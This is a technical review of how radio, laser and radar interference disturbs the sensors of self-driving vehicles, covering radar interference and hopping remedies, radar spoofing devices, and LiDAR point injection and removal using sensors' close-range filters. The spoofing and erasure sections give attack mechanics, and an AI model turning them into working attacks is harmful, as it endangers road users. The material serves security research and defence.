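# How interference on one sensor defeats learned perception models, and the defences against it

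## How machine perception uses sensor signals, and how those signals are disturbed

Machine perception is the part of an automated system that turns sensor readings into a description of what is around it, where those things are and how they are moving. Self-driving cars, drones and voice assistants depend on it, and most of them use a trained model, usually a neural network, to interpret the readings. The model's only information about its surroundings comes through its input channels, the separate streams of data from sensors such as cameras and radars. Interference is unwanted energy that reaches a sensor, intentionally or not, and it can change the model's output without any change to the model or its software. Most of the published measurements concern road vehicles, so this section uses a car as its example.

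### From a pedestrian to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the road 30 metres ahead of a car at dusk. Light from a street lamp bounces off her coat into the camera, while the car's laser scanner (LiDAR) and radar emit their own energy and detect what reflects back. In each sensor, a transducer converts the arriving energy into a weak electrical signal. An amplifier strengthens that signal, a filter removes unwanted frequencies, and an analog-to-digital converter samples the voltage at regular intervals and records each sample as a number. In their survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020) found roughly this sequence in very different kinds of sensors. They call it a "chain of blind trust" because each component processes whatever arrives as if it were valid.

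Software then processes the converter's output. A detector trained on labelled examples takes in a camera image or a point cloud, the set of 3D points from one LiDAR scan. It outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes across frames, so that the pedestrian is represented as one moving object with a speed and a direction. A prediction module estimates the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, a planner determines that the car must stop, and a controller applies the brakes.

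Interference enters in the analog part of this chain. It can arrive at the transducer together with the legitimate light or sound, or it can get in behind the transducer, since a wire in a circuit also works as an antenna. Yan and colleagues write the sensor as nested functions. For three components the measurement is

y = f₃(f₂(f₁(x, n₁), n₂), n₃)

where x is the true physical signal and n₁ to n₃ are the noise at each component. Their model of an attack adds a second term to each n and changes nothing else. That is most of the difficulty in one line: a deliberate signal occupies the same place in the equation as ordinary noise, and the functions downstream have no separate input by which to tell them apart.

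Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, point out that cryptography can secure the digital link between a sensor and a computer, but nothing authenticates the analog measurement itself. Encryption therefore does not stop a false reading from reaching the computer.

The later stages determine whether the false reading reaches the brakes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 121 papers and drew a graph for each type of attack showing how the error could spread. In one case, an attacker creates a ghost vehicle in LiDAR data. The ghost has to appear very close to the car to trigger hard braking directly, and creating objects within about 5 metres remains difficult against modern sensors. A ghost at medium range that persists over many frames is easier to produce. The tracker assigns it a path, the prediction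 module extends that path into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted collision. The tracker can also turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. The graphs are based on expert judgement, so they show possible routes but not their probabilities.

### What the sensors measure

A camera measures how much visible light falls on each pixel. It is a passive sensor, meaning it emits nothing and depends on light from elsewhere. Its images are detailed and cheap to obtain, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance. Automotive cameras have a filter that blocks infrared light above roughly 700 nanometres, though some light from a strong enough source can get through.

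LiDAR is an active sensor that emits laser pulses and times their reflections. *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* reports that early automotive units worked at 905 nanometres and reached about 100 metres. Later units at 1,550 nanometres can use stronger pulses without endangering eyes and reach up to 300 metres. A pulse reflected by a pedestrian 30 metres away returns after about 200 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres.

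Car radar is also an active sensor, emitting radio waves at around 77 gigahertz. It usually sends a chirp, a signal whose frequency rises or falls steadily, and compares it with the echo to measure distance and speed together. It works out direction from differences between the echoes its antennas receive. Radar has coarser resolution than a camera or LiDAR, and the strength of the echo depends on the material. Metal reflects strongly, while *AD²* (2026) describes wood as virtually transparent to radar. A person therefore tends to return a much weaker echo than a parked car.

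A microphone is passive and measures changes in air pressure, nominally between 20 hertz and 20 kilohertz, the range of human hearing. It matters mainly for devices that take spoken commands. Satellite navigation receivers are also passive. They pick up faint radio signals from orbit, which the car uses to calculate its position.

The designers of an active sensor know what signal it sent, so they can test whether a return matches, which nobody can do for ambient light or sound. But anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can also pick up that signal.

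### Four disturbances, and altered scenes

Natural degradation is the loss of signal to weather, darkness, dirt or sunlight. Fog scatters light, glare washes out part of an image, and drops on a lens bend the light passing through them. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* reports controlled experiments in which rain of 45 millimetres an hour shortened the distance at which LiDAR recognised objects by about 30% and removed 45% of the valid points. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, no points appeared beyond 20 metres, so a pedestrian at 30 metres would be missing from the point cloud. Another review, *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, gives a fall in LiDAR range from 2 kilometres to 1.2 in rain of only 2 millimetres an hour. The loss is proportionally larger in this lighter rain because the beam travels much farther through it, so neither percentage applies at other distances.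 Radio waves at 77 gigahertz pass through rain and fog with much less loss, although intense rain adds false short-range echoes.

Unintended interference comes from other devices operating normally. When two cars have similar radars that share a band, one radar can receive the other's chirps. A LiDAR can also pick up light from another LiDAR. The problem grows as more vehicles carry these sensors.

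Jamming is deliberate interference meant to stop a sensor from measuring. The attacker sends enough energy to drown out the real signal, for example by aiming ultrasound at a parking sensor. The sensor then returns no measurement or a useless one, which the system may be able to detect.

In spoofing, the attacker sends a forged signal that the sensor accepts as a real measurement. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting readings as legitimate-looking but wrong. An injection attack makes the sensor report something that is not there. A removal attack uses forged signals or jamming to make a real object disappear from the data.

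These categories sort disturbances by cause, but different causes often disturb a sensor in the same physical way. Low sun and a hand-held lamp, for example, can both blind a camera. The cause still matters for testing. Engineers can estimate how often weather and traffic cause errors by sampling them, but an attacker looks for the worst case and repeats it. A low average error rate in ordinary driving is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand deliberate interference.

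This report excludes attacks that change the scene, such as a sticker on a stop sign, because the camera records the altered scene correctly and the error occurs in the model. Yan and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a hairdryer pointed at a thermometer. The reading rises, but it is the true temperature of the air at the thermometer, so redesigning the sensor would not help. Xiao and colleagues exclude such physical attacks from their survey for the same reason. Some techniques look alike but differ in this respect. A projector that casts a pattern onto a road sign alters the scene, while a laser shone into the lens interferes with the measurement. An adversarial perturbation, a change to the input computed to make a particular model err, can be introduced either through the scene or through the measurement.

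### How a receiver fails

A receiver can fail by saturating, because each of its components has a maximum output. A light-sensitive material can release only so many charges, and an amplifier cannot put out more voltage than its supply allows. Beyond that maximum, the output stays constant as the input grows, which is called clipping. If a bright beam drives a whole region of an image to the maximum pixel value, a pedestrian and the wall behind her have the same value there, and no later processing can recover the difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that erasing an object from radar data requires saturation, which limits the attacker's range because the signal weakens with distance.

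Weaker interference can do damage by raising the noise floor, the level of background energy in the receiver. A receiver can detect an echo only if the echo stands clearly above this level, so faint echoes disappear first when the floor rises. A radar may then keep detecting the truck ahead but lose the pedestrian beside it. Because the radar still delivers plausible data, this loss is harder to notice than a complete blackout.

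The remaining failure does not require high power, and the amplifier, filter and converter all work as designed. The receiver processes a false signal as genuine because the signal has the properties that the circuit selects for, namely a suitable frequency and, in an active sensor, arrival when an echo could be expected.

Sensors can also be disturbed by signals they were not designed to measure. Xiao and colleagues divide these into two types. Out-of-range signals are of the right physical type but outside the intended strength or frequency, such as ultrasound that a microphone's circuitry records as audible sound. Cross-field signals are of a different physical type, such as laser light that makes a microphone produce a voice signal. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen survey only interference through such unintended paths. They exclude jamming, and also forged LiDAR and radar echoes, which use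 the band the sensor was built to receive. Surveys of "sensor attacks" therefore often differ in which attacks they cover.

### Fusion, attackers and measures

Sensor fusion combines several input channels into one estimate of the scene. Designs differ in where the combination happens.

- Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data, for instance by projecting LiDAR points onto the camera image before a network extracts anything from either. It needs exact knowledge of how the sensors sit relative to each other.
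- Feature-level fusion passes each channel through its own network first and merges the resulting arrays of numbers, often on a grid that represents the road from above. A shared final stage then produces the boxes.
- Late fusion lets each channel produce its own boxes and compares the results. A camera box and a LiDAR box count as the same pedestrian if they overlap enough, commonly measured as the area they share divided by the area they cover together.

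The names for types of sensor fusion vary between papers. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, April 2026), a review of attacks on vehicle perception, recognises only early and late fusion, and it classes a design that merges features after separate encoders as early fusion.

Researchers also classify attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and gradients, which show how small changes in the input shift the output. A black-box attacker knows none of these and must either observe the system's behaviour or prepare the attack on another model, in which case it may not transfer. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture without the trained weights. For radar, Zhang and colleagues use the same terms for knowledge of the transmitted waveform. An attack can therefore be black-box with respect to the neural network but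 still require detailed knowledge of the sensor, and papers do not always make clear which kind of knowledge their label describes.

Three measures recur in the experiments. Average precision (AP) scores a detector from 0 to 100. It is the area under the curve of precision (the share of reported objects that are real) against recall (the share of real objects that are reported) as the confidence threshold falls. The mean of AP over classes is called mAP. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model reports the false object or misses the real one. Probability of detection is how often the system reports an object that is present, under stated conditions. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* puts it below 50% for LiDAR and distant objects in heavy rain. Probability of detection does not account for false alarms, so it means little without the false-alarm rate.

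An attack can have a high success rate while AP also remains high. Suppose a detector finds all 1,000 pedestrians in 100 frames, 10 per frame, with no false alarms, so its AP is 100. An attacker then tries to erase the nearest pedestrian in every frame and succeeds in 90 frames, for an attack success rate of 90%. The detector still finds 910 of the 1,000 pedestrians, so its AP is 91, even though it misses the person most at risk in most frames. Injecting phantoms may not lower AP at all. If the attacker instead adds one phantom to every frame, and the detector reports each phantom with lower confidence than any real pedestrian, the success rate is 100% and AP remains 100, because the precision-recall curve reaches full recall before the first phantom is counted.

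Success rates must also be compared carefully, because some experiments count frames and others count whole trials. Zhang and colleagues treat any per-frame rate under 90% as an intermittent error.

### What researchers have studied

Khan and colleagues selected 48 papers, published between 2019 and 2025, from 124 candidates. Their main table lists 17 attacks on cameras, 17 on LiDAR, 7 on radar and 7 on fusion systems. Of the 48 papers, 41 manipulate the input to the sensors, and only 15 include real-world tests; the others rely on simulators or recorded datasets. Several of the seven fusion papers test how the fused system responds when a single channel is corrupted. Khan and colleagues also demonstrate their own attack on a fusion system in simulation.

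The review counts attacks that alter the scene together with those that interfere with the sensor's signal. Most of its camera papers use stickers, patches or objects, so fewer than 17 study interference with cameras. The LiDAR and radar papers more often attack the signal.

Sixteen of the 48 papers propose fusion as a defence, often without measuring whether it would have stopped the attack they had just demonstrated. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system that fuses its sensors. The two surveys share many papers, so their counts are not independent. Still, most published success rates are for a sensor working alone, while many vehicles use more than one.

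## Radars that interfere with one another, and false radar echoes

A car radar measures distance by comparing the chirp it is transmitting with the echo coming back. If the chirp rises by α hertz every second, an echo from distance R arrives τ = 2R/c seconds after it left, where c is the speed of light. In that time the transmitted frequency has risen by ατ. The receiver multiplies the two signals, a step engineers call mixing, and keeps a tone at the difference between their frequencies:

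f = ατ = 2αR/c

A more distant object therefore gives a higher tone. In *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, Longman, Mardiks and colleagues at General Motors (2026) tested a radar whose chirps rise by 26 megahertz per microsecond. On that radar, the echo from a pedestrian 30 metres away takes 0.2 microseconds to return, so it produces a tone of 5.2 megahertz. A Fourier transform of the samples from one chirp sorts the tones by frequency, and so sorts the objects by distance.

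The radar measures speed by comparing the echoes of many chirps. The General Motors radar sends 512 chirps in a burst, one every 27.4 microseconds, at a wavelength just under 4 millimetres. If the pedestrian walks towards a stationary car at 1 metre per second, the round trip shortens by about 0.055 millimetres between chirps. That hardly changes the tone's frequency, but it shifts its phase by about 5 degrees each time. A second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps, converts this steady shift into a speed. The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid of distance against speed in which each object appears as a peak.

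### What another radar's chirp becomes

The receiver mixes everything that reaches it in this way, including chirps from other cars. Suppose the victim's chirp starts at frequency f_v with slope α_v, and another radar's chirp, with start f_i and slope α_i, arrives τ seconds after the victim's began. Longman and colleagues show that the mixed signal is

x(t) = exp[j2π(f_m t + ½α_m t²)], with f_m = f_v − f_i + α_i τ and α_m = α_v − α_i

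After mixing, the interfering signal has frequency f_m + α_m t at time t, where α_m is the difference between the two radars' chirp slopes. If the slopes are equal, α_m is zero and the signal is a steady tone at f_m. An echo has the same form, so the radar assigns the tone a distance and may report a ghost object there. The General Motors radar filters out tones above about 25 megahertz, so for an identical radar starting at the same frequency to create a ghost, the two radars' chirps would have to align to within about a microsecond. They must also stay aligned over many chirps for the energy to collect in one cell of the map.

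If the two radars' chirps have different slopes, the frequency of the interference sweeps across the receiver's band. With a difference of 10 megahertz per microsecond, it crosses the 25-megahertz band in 2.5 microseconds, about 13% of the radar's 18.9-microsecond chirp. This short burst contains every frequency in the band, so the Fourier transform spreads its energy over all distances and the noise floor rises. When the slopes are closer, the sweep is slower and corrupts more samples.

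In *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) call interference between similar waveforms "correlated" and interference between different waveforms "uncorrelated". (FMCW, or frequency-modulated continuous wave, is the technical name for chirp radar.) They expect correlated interference to be common because manufacturers use a limited number of configurations.

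### The one-way advantage

An interfering signal travels one way to the victim, while an echo has to travel out and back. Bazzi and colleagues give the received power in each case. With transmitted power P, antenna gains G_t and G_r, and wavelength λ, a direct signal from distance d arrives with power

P_direct = P G_t G_r λ² / ((4π)² d²)

and an echo from an object at the same distance with power

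P_echo = P_direct × σ / (4πd²)

Here σ is the object's radar cross-section, the area that would account for the strength of its echo. The ratio of the direct signal's strength to the echo's is 4πd²/σ. With the 10 square metres that Bazzi and colleagues use for a car, the direct signal is about 3,100 times stronger at 50 metres, or 35 decibels (dB, a logarithmic scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten). At 100 metres it is 41 dB stronger. By the same equations, the signal from a radar 2.8 kilometres away, with a clear line of sight and its beam pointing at the victim, would be as strong as the echo from a car at 50 metres.

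Signal processing can overcome all of this advantage, but only if the interference is uncorrelated. An echo keeps a constant frequency, so its samples add in phase across all the chirps. The General Motors radar takes about 472 samples in each of 512 chirps, which raises an echo by 54 dB relative to anything that behaves like noise. The sweep in the example above also occupies only 13% of each chirp, which adds about 9 dB. By this idealised calculation, the echo from the car at 50 metres starts 35 dB below the interfering signal and ends about 28 dB above the noise floor that the signal creates.

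That margin shrinks quickly with distance, since an echo weakens with the fourth power of range. A car at 200 metres returns 24 dB less than one at 50 metres. With the interfering radar still at 50 metres, about 4 dB would be left, too little for reliable detection. Correlated interference is worse, because processing adds up a steady tone in step, just as it does an echo. If the alignment holds over the whole burst, processing gives the echo no advantage over the interference, and the ghost can appear 35 dB stronger than a real car at the interfering radar's distance.

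### What General Motors simulated and measured

Longman and colleagues simulated a six-lane highway between concrete walls, with 49, 143 or 334 vehicles. Each equipped vehicle had one forward radar, three radars (the forward one and two at the rear corners) or seven radars covering all sides. They varied the share of vehicles with radar and computed the probability of detection, defined as the fraction of measurement bursts in which the radar under test detected its target.

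In the lightest traffic it stayed above 95%. In heavier traffic, when most vehicles carried radar, it fell below 20% in the worst cases, and the decline was steepest with seven radars per vehicle. Medium density was worse than high density, because in dense traffic the cars in between block the signals. In the example layouts, 33 of the 143 vehicles had a clear line of sight to the test car at medium density, compared with 23 of the 334 at high density.

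However, how much a traffic jam reduces interference depends on whether the model lets vehicles reflect signals. In this simulation, walls reflect signals but vehicles only block them. Bazzi and colleagues let vehicles reflect signals too. They also found that forward radars receive fewer direct signals as traffic gets denser, but the total number of signals rose once they counted reflections. They call dense but uncongested traffic the critical case for forward radars, although in their results failures generally became more frequent with density. It is therefore safest to read the General Motors finding as a statement about direct interference.

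Longman and colleagues also measured interference on real radars. They placed up to 30 short-range radars 7 metres from three test radars (A, B and C) in an echo-free chamber. Radar A's noise floor rose by 2.5 dB with 5 interfering radars, 5 dB with 15 and 8 dB with 30. With the same numbers of interfering radars, radar B's signal-to-noise ratio fell by about 1, 2.5 and 4 dB, so sensitivity to interference varies considerably between designs.

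An outdoor test used 15 radars, placed 5, 10 and 15 metres from radar A, to imitate more powerful ones at 55, 110 and 165 metres. The noise floor rose by 6.5 dB, which shortens the maximum range by 31%. The simulation matched the measured rise to within 1.5 dB, which supports its treatment of the noise floor, but nobody has checked the 20% detection figure against real traffic.

Radar B lost much more in its own outdoor test. A target at 180 metres began to fade once 7 interfering radars were on and became undetectable after 12. With all 30 on, maximum range dropped from 200 metres to 80, which corresponds to a loss of about 16 dB under the fourth-power law. The first 20 interfering radars used the simulation's waveforms, and the last 10 used waveforms similar to radar B's. For a reflector at 60 metres, signal-to-noise ratio dropped most sharply when those last 10 switched on, as expected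 from the argument about slopes.

The output sent to the rest of the car depends on the detector at the end of the radar's processing. Radar C compares each cell of the map with a fixed threshold. When the noise rose above that threshold in the chamber, the radar reported many objects that did not exist. Radar B sets its threshold from the average level of the neighbouring cells, a method called cell-averaging CFAR (constant false alarm rate). Its threshold rose with the noise, so it produced no such false alarms but missed weak objects. If a model receives only radar B's list of detections, its input contains no direct sign that objects were missed.

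### Remedies that keep radars apart

MOSARIM, a European research project, published recommendations against radar interference in 2012. Longman and colleagues tested four of its remedies in their simulated traffic.

| Remedy | How it separates radars | Effect on probability of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined frequency | Each mounting position has its own part of the band | Clear gain, fading when many vehicles carry seven radars |
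| Predefined polarisation | Radars transmit waves oriented at right angles, for about 15 dB of suppression | Moderate gain, smaller than from frequency separation |
| Time dithering | Each radar puts random delays between its chirps | Almost none |
| Time-frequency coding | Synchronised radars use separate slots of time and frequency | Largest gain, still high when most vehicles carry radar |

Giving radars separate frequency bands leaves each with less bandwidth, which makes its range resolution coarser. The smallest difference in range at which a radar can tell two objects apart is c/2B, where c is the speed of light and B is the chirp's bandwidth. A 1.5 gigahertz chirp therefore resolves 10 centimetres, and a 150 megahertz chirp resolves 1 metre. Bazzi and colleagues are sceptical of using polarisation to reduce interference, because bumpers rotate the polarisation of waves passing through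 them and signals arriving from the side do not meet the receiver at a right angle.

The poor result for dithering is weak evidence of how it would perform among identical radars, because the General Motors simulation gave every radar randomly chosen chirp settings. Dithering uses random delays to prevent another radar's tone from building up at one distance, and the simulation had few persistent tones to break up. Time-frequency coding did best by a wide margin, but it is also the hardest to introduce because the radars need a common clock, for example from satellite navigation, and the manufacturers need a common scheme. Bazzi and colleagues do not expect agreement on coordinated methods for several years.

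They therefore studied random frequency hopping, which requires no agreement. In their model, every car carries identical radars, so all the interference is correlated. A forward radar sends frames of 2,000 chirps. A frame counts as lost if another radar corrupts at least 5% of its chirps, and three lost frames in a row count as a failure. The settings are for 140 gigahertz, a band being considered because today's radars mostly share the 4 gigahertz between 77 and 81.

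Hopping to a new frequency for every frame did better than keeping a fixed one, since two radars that collide in one frame will probably separate in the next. Hopping for every chirp did far better still, but only with enough bandwidth. By the paper's equations, one interfering radar that transmits throughout the victim's frame corrupts about 5.8% of the victim's chirps in 1.5 gigahertz of spectrum, just over the limit. In 3 gigahertz it corrupts about 2.8%, and the frame remains usable. With less than 1.5 gigahertz and more than 20 potential interferers, the probability of losing three frames in a row was well above 50% for both kinds of hopping.

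The calculation tests whether any single radar exceeds the 5% limit, but does not add up the chirps corrupted by several radars. Chirp-by-chirp hopping spreads the interference thinly over many radars, so the calculation probably overstates the benefit of hopping in heavy traffic.

Bazzi and colleagues also tested a compass method from MOSARIM, which assigns each radar a channel according to the direction it faces. The method reduced the number of interferers but left each radar less bandwidth to hop in, and in most cases it made failures more frequent. Cutting the share of time each radar transmits from 50% to 25% made failures about ten times rarer.

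A radar can also hop only when it detects interference. Miccoli, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance and Collision Detection Strategies*, compared two ways of deciding when to hop. In collision avoidance, the radar measures the power in its band during the idle gap between frames and hops if the power is too high. In collision detection, it counts corrupted chirps while it transmits and hops if there are too many. They simulated a highway with 150 vehicles per kilometre and treated a frame as usable until 20% of its chirps were corrupted.

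For forward radars, collision detection worked best when bandwidth was scarce, because nearly every frequency was in use and a radar that moved at the first faint signal might leave a tolerable frequency for a worse one. Collision avoidance did better than collision detection as bandwidth grew, and chirp-by-chirp hopping was best only when bandwidth was very large. For corner radars, whose chirps are ten times wider, collision avoidance beat simple frame hopping only with more than 6 gigahertz of bandwidth, and both did much worse than chirp-by-chirp hopping. Miccoli and colleagues caution that changing frequency arbitrarily at every chirp is still difficult in practice.

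*Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces random choice with learning. Each radar tries combinations of frequency and start time, scores them by signal quality and gradually uses the better ones more often. With four radars and 21 combinations, random choice left about 35% of the slots in collision. The two learning rules reduced this to about 3% and to zero within roughly a dozen frames, or less than a tenth of a second. Under random choice, signal quality fell by about 3 dB for each radar added, from 28 dB with three radars to 16 dB with seven. These results come from simulations in which every radar follows the same rule. The results for hopping and collision avoidance also come from simulated traffic, so none of these methods has had a test like the one with 30 real radars.

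### Neural networks that clean the signal

Any remaining interference must be removed after reception. The simplest method sets the corrupted samples to zero, but this also removes part of every echo and smears the peaks along the speed axis. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reconstruct the clean signal. *Cross-Technology Interference* (2025), a survey, describes a convolutional network that turns a noisy spectrogram into a clean range profile, trained on recordings from a 77-gigahertz radar with and without interference. It also describes a recurrent network, which processes samples in sequence, designed for up to 5 targets and 8 sources of interference. Other networks work on the range-Doppler map, and in one design the object detector's errors help train the cleaning network.

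Pan and colleagues write that these methods weaken as the number of interferers grows, because the interference then overlaps the echoes in both time and frequency. They give no measurements for this, but a rough calculation makes it plausible. If one sweep corrupts 13% of a chirp, the clean 87% gives a network plenty of context to fill the gap. With 8 sweeps crossing at random moments, about a third of the chirp remains clean. With 20, a number Bazzi and colleagues find possible for forward radars, only 6% remains clean, and the network would have to fill in most of the signal from patterns in its training data. This case is pessimistic, since few interferers will hit every chirp, and it is well outside the range for which the recurrent network was designed.

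Oswald and Pernkopf (2026), in *FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation based on the Fractional Fourier Transform*, avoid neural networks because nobody has yet proven their robustness in this safety-critical role. Their method uses the transform to compress an interfering sweep into a narrow spike, then deletes the spike and repeats until none stands out. On synthetic data with one to three interfering radars, it preserved real objects better than zeroing and produced fewer false ones. They did not compare it with a neural network.

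Correlated interference defeats both approaches because it produces a steady tone, as a real object does. Oswald and Pernkopf search only for sweeps so that they leave steady tones alone, and a network trained to preserve those tones would also preserve a ghost.

### Deliberate false echoes

A spoofer creates that ghost on purpose. If the forged chirp has the same slope as the victim's, its delay sets the ghost's apparent distance, and the change in phase from chirp to chirp sets the ghost's apparent speed. The spoofer needs little power because its signal travels only one way, whereas a real echo travels out and back. Accidental ghosts depend on signals happening to align, but an attacker who knows the waveform can maintain the alignment for as long as needed. The attacker's main difficulty is learning the waveform and staying synchronised with it.

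Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, forged distance and speed together with a single rogue radar, a prototype built on a software-defined radio. The two must agree, because a simple physical check exposes any ghost (false object) whose measured speed does not match the rate at which its distance changes. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) claims the first truly wireless attacks on automotive-grade radars, with several moving ghosts at chosen angles. The attacks also used noise to hide physical objects from the radar.

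The General Motors measurements help to explain how noise can hide an object. An adaptive detection threshold rises with the noise around an object, so the noise causes no false alarm, but a weak echo falls below the threshold. Zhang and colleagues' survey concluded that erasing an object from radar data requires saturation. That seems too strong for distant or faint objects, because a target at 180 metres vanished once a dozen ordinary radars had raised the noise.

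The attack in *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) doesn't require knowing the victim radar's waveform beforehand. This black-box attack, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024, estimates the radar's settings from its transmissions in real time, then adds, removes or moves objects in its data. Hunt and colleagues tested a prototype against real radar hardware, which shows that the attack is feasible but not how often it would succeed on the road. They write that earlier work had only added false objects, which is hard to reconcile with the removals reported in 2022.

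Another design doesn't require the attacker to estimate the chirp's timing. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes mmSpoof, a device that shifts the frequency of the victim's own signal and reflects it back. The reflection therefore has the right slope and timing, and the shift determines the false distance and speed. In tests with commercial car radars in moving traffic, it worked at more than 100 metres. Because the signal has to travel both ways, the attacker loses the one-way advantage and must compensate with amplification or a strong reflector.

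Frequency hopping would hinder an attacker who transmits forged chirps, since a chirp on the wrong frequency falls outside the receiver's filter. It should do much less against a reflecting device, because the reflected signal changes frequency whenever the radar does. If the car's fusion model combines radar with other sensors, rejecting the false echo may depend on those sensors.

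## LiDAR: injected and erased points

One of the sensors that could contradict a false radar echo is the LiDAR. It records the time τ₀ at which it fires an infrared pulse and the time τ₁ at which light comes back, and uses the speed of light c to compute the range:

R = ½c(τ₁ − τ₀)

The point's direction does not come from the returning light. The sensor takes it from where the laser was pointing when it fired.

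After each pulse, the receiver detects echoes for a limited time. Many of the attack papers use the Velodyne VLP-16, an older spinning sensor with 16 beams. Its window lasts about 667 nanoseconds, long enough for an echo to return from 100 metres (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2023, *You Can't See Me*). Within that window, a basic sensor accepts any sufficiently strong peak of the right wavelength as its own echo, because nothing in a plain pulse identifies the laser that sent it. The echo from a wall 40 metres ahead arrives after 267 nanoseconds, but if a stronger pulse from someone else's laser arrives after 67 nanoseconds, the sensor records a point at 10 metres.

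The attacker's laser doesn't have to be exactly where the false point appears, because the sensor accepts light from a range of angles. Timing the pulse is harder. In the simplest attack, the attacker detects the LiDAR's pulse and sends back a copy, which can't arrive before light has made the round trip. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) points out that the false point therefore never appears closer than the attacker. To make it appear any closer, the attacker has to predict when the sensor will fire and in which direction. Older spinning sensors repeat a fixed pattern, which manufacturers often publish in the manual.

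### Injection: from 200 points to 16,000

In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Sun, Cao and colleagues could reliably inject at most 200 points into a VLP-16 scan. The sensor takes 80 measurements per degree, or 28,800 in a full turn, so they controlled less than 1% of the scan.

Adv-LiDAR, an attack from 2019, needed only 60 injected points to make Apollo 2.5, Baidu's driving software, report a nonexistent vehicle just ahead of the car. A real vehicle there should return about 2,000. The pattern was tuned to one model and did not transfer directly to detectors of other designs. Sun and colleagues found a more general weakness: detectors have to recognise cars that return few points because they are distant or mostly hidden behind another car. An attacker can imitate such a sparse pattern and place it directly in front of the victim. Software can check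 for this, because an unobstructed car at that distance should return far more points.

By 2023, lasers could inject thousands of points. According to the survey *Navigating Threats* (2024), *PLA-LiDAR* (2023) shaped and positioned injected points so that a detector would report a false object or miss a real one. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum below 3,000 points for a laser attack on the VLP-16, but Cao and colleagues overwrote every point across 45 degrees of the same sensor's view, which works out at 3,600 points.

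Jin and colleagues injected more than 16,000 false points using a radio signal instead of light. They sent the signal into the LiDAR's wiring, shaped so that the receiving circuit registered it as a series of laser echoes. A laser affects only the part of the scan in which the sensor faces it, which was less than 35 degrees in their comparison. Radio energy enters the circuit almost regardless of where the sensor is pointing, so the false points formed a wall all the way around the sensor and filled more than half of the scan.

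The same method drew the outline of a pedestrian in the data of two sensors. Jin and colleagues judged injection by the number of points and control over their shape, and did not report whether a detector accepted the outline as a person. The growth to 16,000 points gives an attacker control over larger shapes and more of the scan. It does not mean that detectors have become easier to deceive, since 60 points had once been enough to create a false vehicle.

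Sato and colleagues used a laser to inject a ghost wall at a fixed place on the road while a car with a VLP-32c, another older Velodyne sensor, drove towards it at 60 km/h. On average, the wall contained 248 points when the car was 50 to 60 metres away, 1,016 at 20 to 30 metres and 410 in the last 10 metres. They argue that a wall 20 metres away, roughly the braking distance at that speed, would force hard braking even if it appeared in only a few frames.

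In a separate test, a small self-driving vehicle travelling at 15 km/h stopped in front of such a wall and stayed there throughout the attack. It ran Autoware, an open-source driving system, with a detector that groups neighbouring points and treats any dense enough group as an obstacle. A trained network also responds to shape, so the result is weaker evidence about trained models.

Injected points can also mislead a vehicle about its own position. Many robots and cars locate themselves by matching each LiDAR scan to earlier ones. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) moved false points in a coordinated way to make the estimated position drift. They report that this works in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed because the scans contained many real features. They also report that motion sensors on the vehicle can reveal the drift.

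### Removal by the sensor's own filters

A removal attack can use the same kind of forged pulse. One laser shot may produce several echoes, for example from a window and from the person behind it. By default, most spinning LiDARs report only the strongest echo, on the assumption that it comes from a nearby object. If a forged pulse is stronger than the echo from a pedestrian, the sensor reports a false point at another distance along the same line instead of hers. Replacing all her points removes her from the scan, but the false points remain in the data.

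Cao and colleagues found a way to erase real points. LiDARs and driving software discard returns from very close range, because reflections from rain or the car's own roof can clutter the data. The VLP-16 discards returns from within 40 centimetres, and Apollo extends that limit to 90 centimetres for this sensor. Cao and colleagues timed their pulses so that the forged echoes appeared to come from inside this zone. The sensor kept the forged echo because it was the strongest, and a filter then deleted it, so the detector received neither the real point nor the false one. Setting the software's limit to zero would not prevent this, because the sensor has its own internal limit. Recording two echoes per shot did not prevent it either, because the forged pulses were strong enough to displace the real echo.

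To hide an object completely, the attacker has to cover its full width as seen from the sensor. At distance d, an attack across an angle Δθ covers a width of 2d sin(Δθ/2), so 8 degrees covers 1.4 metres at 10 metres. Cao and colleagues simulated this attack on 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles in KITTI, a public dataset of driving recordings. On average, they needed 8 degrees to remove a pedestrian completely and 24 degrees to remove a vehicle.

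The trained detectors missed the objects well before that. The confidence of PointPillars, a widely used neural detector for point clouds, fell below its threshold at 2 degrees for pedestrians and 6 for vehicles. For Apollo's network, the angles were 3 degrees for pedestrians and 15 for vehicles. Pedestrians are especially easy to hide because they return few points.

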